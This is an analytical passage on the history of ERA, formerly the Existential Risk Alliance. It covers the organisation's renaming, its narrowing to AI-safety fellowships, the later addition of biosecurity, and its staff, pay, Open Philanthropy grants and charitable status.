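The Existential Risk Alliance probably shortened its name to ERA in early 2024. Rethink Priorities still used the long name in late 2023 in its list of projects sponsored that year, and Good Ventures recorded a grant to the "Existential Risks Alliance" in January 2024. Outside organisations can be slow to update a name, so ERA may have stopped using it earlier. By May 2025, Open Philanthropy's grant list had "ERA" as the recipient but kept "Existential Risk Alliance" in the grant's title. Open Philanthropy calls the recipient "Existential Risk Alliance (now ERA)" on its page about the 2023 grant, updated in April 2025. The old name still appeared in a 2026 notice for ERA's fellowship on a Canadian youth site.

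ERA does not appear to have publicly explained why it shortened its name. The most likely reason is its new focus on AI, which it announced in the same post, although the old name would still have been accurate for a programme about one existential risk. The short name also avoids "existential risk", a term that outsiders may not know. A reader had raised this problem with CERI's course in 2022.

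ERA now uses its name mainly as a word, and its current site does not spell out the letters. In 2025, ERA described its work on its website as reducing risks "in an ERA of transformative AI", and the first line of its *Summer 2026 Fellowship* has a similar pun.

### Why AI alone

In a note at the end of the 2024 call, ERA said it was now focusing on AI because it wanted to direct its resources towards "an increasingly capable emerging technology". It advised people interested in other existential risks to consider a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago.

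Moritz von Knebel, who had managed the AI governance fellows in 2023, pointed out in the comments that AI had already fitted that description the year before, and asked why ERA had now dropped everything else.

ERA replied with two arguments. The first was that it could easily find mentors and managers in Cambridge, because the city had a strong community of AI researchers and ERA was working closely with several of their centres and shared its office with the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. The second, which ERA considered more important, was that its AI alumni had done especially well. Four of the six alumni featured on its website had gone on to AI safety projects. ERA thought that people early in their careers could make a difference more easily in AI than in established fields such as nuclear security.

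Von Knebel thought the comparison of alumni was unfair. He remembered the AI fellows as considerably more senior than the others, some with several years of work experience. There had also been more of them, and jobs in AI had multiplied. On location, he noted that the Cambridge research centres had been there all along, and asked whether, by the same logic, having the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk nearby would be a reason to cover a broader set of risks.

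Gideon Futerman, the former manager for climate change, added that London might be a better place for a programme devoted to AI, because so many people there worked on AI governance. He thought Cambridge's particular strength was collaboration across different risks, and many fellows had said they valued having colleagues from other subjects. He also thought the numbers were too small to compare, as there had been only seven climate fellows. Five of them were in the 2023 programme, and by his count only three of those five had been available for work for more than three months. In one of the non-AI subjects, he wrote, 75% of the 2022 fellows already had jobs or PhD offers related to existential risk from AI.

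The objections to the alumni argument are convincing. If half of ERA's alumni had worked on AI, a random sample of six would include at least four who had done so about a third of the time. ERA also did not choose the six at random, but picked the stories it wanted to feature.

Futerman himself gave a better argument for the change, which was that AI had more jobs for talented junior people. But he doubted that this was decisive, because many of the AI fellows might have got those jobs without ERA. Fellows in some other subjects had less background in existential risk, so the programme might have changed their careers more. On balance he thought the argument favoured the switch, though he was far from sure, and this seems about right. ERA's 2023 estimate of alumni careers had the same weakness, since some alumni might have had those careers without ERA.

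Funding may also have influenced the focus on AI. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grant covered existential risks in general, but its grant for the 2024 programme was for a fellowship on "reducing risks from advanced AI". It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy asked for the change or ERA proposed it.

Von Knebel also asked whether ERA would write a new theory of change, and ERA did not answer him in that discussion. ERA described its mission in its call for the 2025 fellowship as reducing "the probability of catastrophic outcomes caused by AI".

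### Biosecurity returns, and the programmes multiply

ERA returned to biosecurity in the autumn of 2025, but only where it overlaps with AI. *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* invited applications for an eight-week programme with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, on the grounds that advances in AI were making biological threats worse. Suggested topics included testing whether AI models can help someone make a weapon, removing dangerous knowledge from models, and adding safeguards to software for designing biological molecules. The 2022 project on DNA screening would have been close to these topics. ERA has not brought back separate programmes on nuclear security or climate change.

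ERA grew quickly after that. According to ERA's *Careers*, it went from one annual fellowship in 2025 to at least five programmes a year by November 2026. Only three appear there by name, so the total presumably counts repeat rounds or other activities separately. The main ones are:

- **ERA:AI Fellowship:** the direct successor to the CERI Fellowship, now with streams in technical AI safety, AI governance and technical AI governance (tools such as audits and hardware checks that help enforce rules on AI).
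- **AIxBiosecurity Fellowship:** the biosecurity programme, which ERA also scheduled for the summer of 2026.
- **Frontier AI Security Residency (FASR):** research and engineering on cybersecurity, hardware and ways to verify what AI developers are doing.
- **Research Scholars:** funded full-time positions of six months or more for the strongest ERA:AI fellows.

The ERA:AI Fellowship has become longer and more frequent. ERA scheduled an eight-week winter round for February and March 2026 and a ten-week round that summer. The next round runs from 18 January to 26 March 2027, and ERA plans to take 30 to 35 fellows, about as many as in 2023.

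According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, each 2027 fellow will receive £10,000, or £1,000 a week, compared with £600 a week in 2023. Fellows must now pay for their own housing, so the real increase is smaller. In August 2026 ERA still listed lodging among the costs it would cover for the 2027 round, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* now describes the stipend as taking rent into account.

ERA tells applicants that the written form should take about two hours, an estimate that proved far too low in 2023. The estimate may be accurate now, but ERA has not published a new survey.

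The fellows' backgrounds have changed more than the size of the cohort. More than 60% of the 2022 fellows were undergraduates. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* has short biographies of 24 people in the ERA:AI cohort, of whom only three are clearly undergraduates and perhaps two more may be. One fellow had spent a decade at Google, and another had advised the office of Spain's prime minister. The fellowship is still field-building, but much of its work is now to move experienced people into AI safety, whereas CERI mostly introduced students to research.

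The fellowships and the residency all appear to run only in Cambridge. ERA says the ERA:AI Fellowship is there, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* lists the residency there too, and the biosecurity fellowship has a Cambridge partner. Some fellows may take part remotely. ERA has held events elsewhere, including a two-day conference on technical AI governance in London, and in 2025 it co-organised an AI security forum in Las Vegas. The main practical advantage of ERA's name is the freedom to open a fellowship in another city, which it has not used so far.

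### Staff and leadership

In December 2024, ERA's team page listed nine people, one more than had run the 2023 programme. Shiralkar was listed as founder and Robert Harling as associate director. Olivia Benoit managed programmes and Stephen Robcraft operations. The other five were research managers, none of whom had held the job in 2023. Several had other commitments, such as a doctorate or a university research post.

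The job notices of September 2025 give more information about who had a lasting job. ERA's *Join the Team* covers five kinds of post, and the table adds the director of operations, a post ERA advertised in June 2026.

| Post | Annual pay, full-time | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Programme manager or director | £45,158–£70,000 | Full-time, no end date |
| Operations associate | £40,320–£45,320 | Full-time, permanent |
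| Research manager, AI | £62,000–£75,000 | About six months; part-time contract or full-time job |
| Research manager, AI and biosecurity | £62,000–£75,000 | Four to six months; part-time contract or full-time job |
| Community health lead | £40,320–£45,320 | Four months; part-time or full-time |
| Director of operations | £80,000–£100,000 | Full-time, permanent |

ERA said it might make the temporary posts permanent. For a 40-hour week, the research managers' pay works out at about £30 to £36 an hour, compared with £25 in 2023. They earned more than the operations associates but had less job security. Temporary posts suit a programme that needs managers mainly while fellows are in Cambridge, but they also make it harder to keep managers from one round to the next.

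By December 2026, ERA's team page listed 27 people. Sixteen were research managers: seven for ERA:AI, six for the security residency and three for biosecurity. The other eleven formed the programmes team, including Shiralkar, programme director Jonathan Dannevig and director of operations Marcus Norton.

Shiralkar was the only person who had also been on the page two years earlier. She is still listed as founder. Nobody on the page is listed as executive director, although the June 2026 advertisement mentioned one. Shiralkar held that post in 2023 and may still hold it.

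Dannevig has an MBA and fifteen years of experience in consulting, business and international policy, and Norton is a former corporate and environmental lawyer. In 2023 a student led the organisation. ERA's careers page still quoted Harrison Gietz as programme director in November 2026, but that title is probably out of date, because the page also quoted a research manager whom ERA now counts among its former staff.

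The 27 people listed may not all work full-time. ERA does not indicate who works part-time, but at least four of the research managers also have positions at other organisations, including the think tank RAND and the research group SaferAI, and the office manager is studying for a master's degree.

The staff also grew more because there are more programmes than because each fellow gets more attention. With seven managers for 30 to 35 people, ERA:AI will have four or five fellows per manager in 2027, about the same as in 2023. Some 2023 fellows complained that their managers were too junior, but the 2027 managers look more experienced. At least four have doctorates, and one has worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

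### The grants

Open Philanthropy first listed the 2024 grant as £809,000. It later cut the published amount to $767,585, or £611,738 at the exchange rate it had used for the original award. This was a 24% reduction, compared with 19% for the 2023 grant. The cause is unclear in both cases.

In 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended £1,876,458 for two research fellowships on AI risks and a conference on technical AI governance, about three times the revised 2024 grant. If the fellowships split the money equally and the conference cost nothing, each fellowship would have had about £938,000, roughly 50% more than the 2024 programme. The grant presumably helped pay for the hiring that began that September.

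With the revised amounts for 2023 and 2024, Open Philanthropy's known grants to ERA total about £3.15 million. ERA's largest expansion was in 2026, but no published grant for that year has been found. ERA must have some funding, since stipends for the winter 2027 round alone will cost £300,000 to £350,000. It could be spending part of the 2025 grant or have newer support that neither ERA nor the funder has announced.

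### ERA's legal form

ERA is probably now a charity of its own, but the evidence is indirect. The best evidence is the June 2026 advertisement for a director of operations, which describes ERA as a "Registered Charity". The new director would prepare papers for ERA's board, make sure ERA complied with charity law, and manage its sponsor licence, the government permission a British employer needs to hire people on certain work visas. A project under fiscal sponsorship would normally leave most of this to its sponsor.

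The label alone would be weak evidence, because advertisers on a jobs site may choose their own category, and a sponsored project might give its sponsor's status. The board and the licence are harder to explain that way. But in its September 2025 job listing, *Programme Manager / Director*, ERA still called itself "a nonprofit project", the phrase Shiralkar had used in 2022. ERA may have become independent between the two notices, or just reused an old description.

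Web searches found no entry for ERA at the Charity Commission for England and Wales or at Companies House, the UK company register. This is weak evidence against ERA's independence, since search engines may miss such entries, "era" is a common word, and the legal entity may have a different name. ERA gives no charity or company number on its team page or in the advertisement.

Its old sponsor's records do not settle the question either. In April 2024, Rethink Priorities still published Shiralkar's testimonial, with an asterisk after ERA's name that may have marked a former client. By May 2026, it had removed the testimonial. On the same page, it identified two other organisations as former projects but did not list all its current ones. Rethink Priorities supported nine sponsored projects in 2025, according to its *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*, but it is unclear whether ERA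 was one of them.

As ERA grew, it would have had a financial reason to leave Rethink Priorities, which now quotes new projects a fee that typically starts at 14%. A 14% fee on the whole 2025 grant would have been about £263,000, enough to pay at least two directors of operations for a year.
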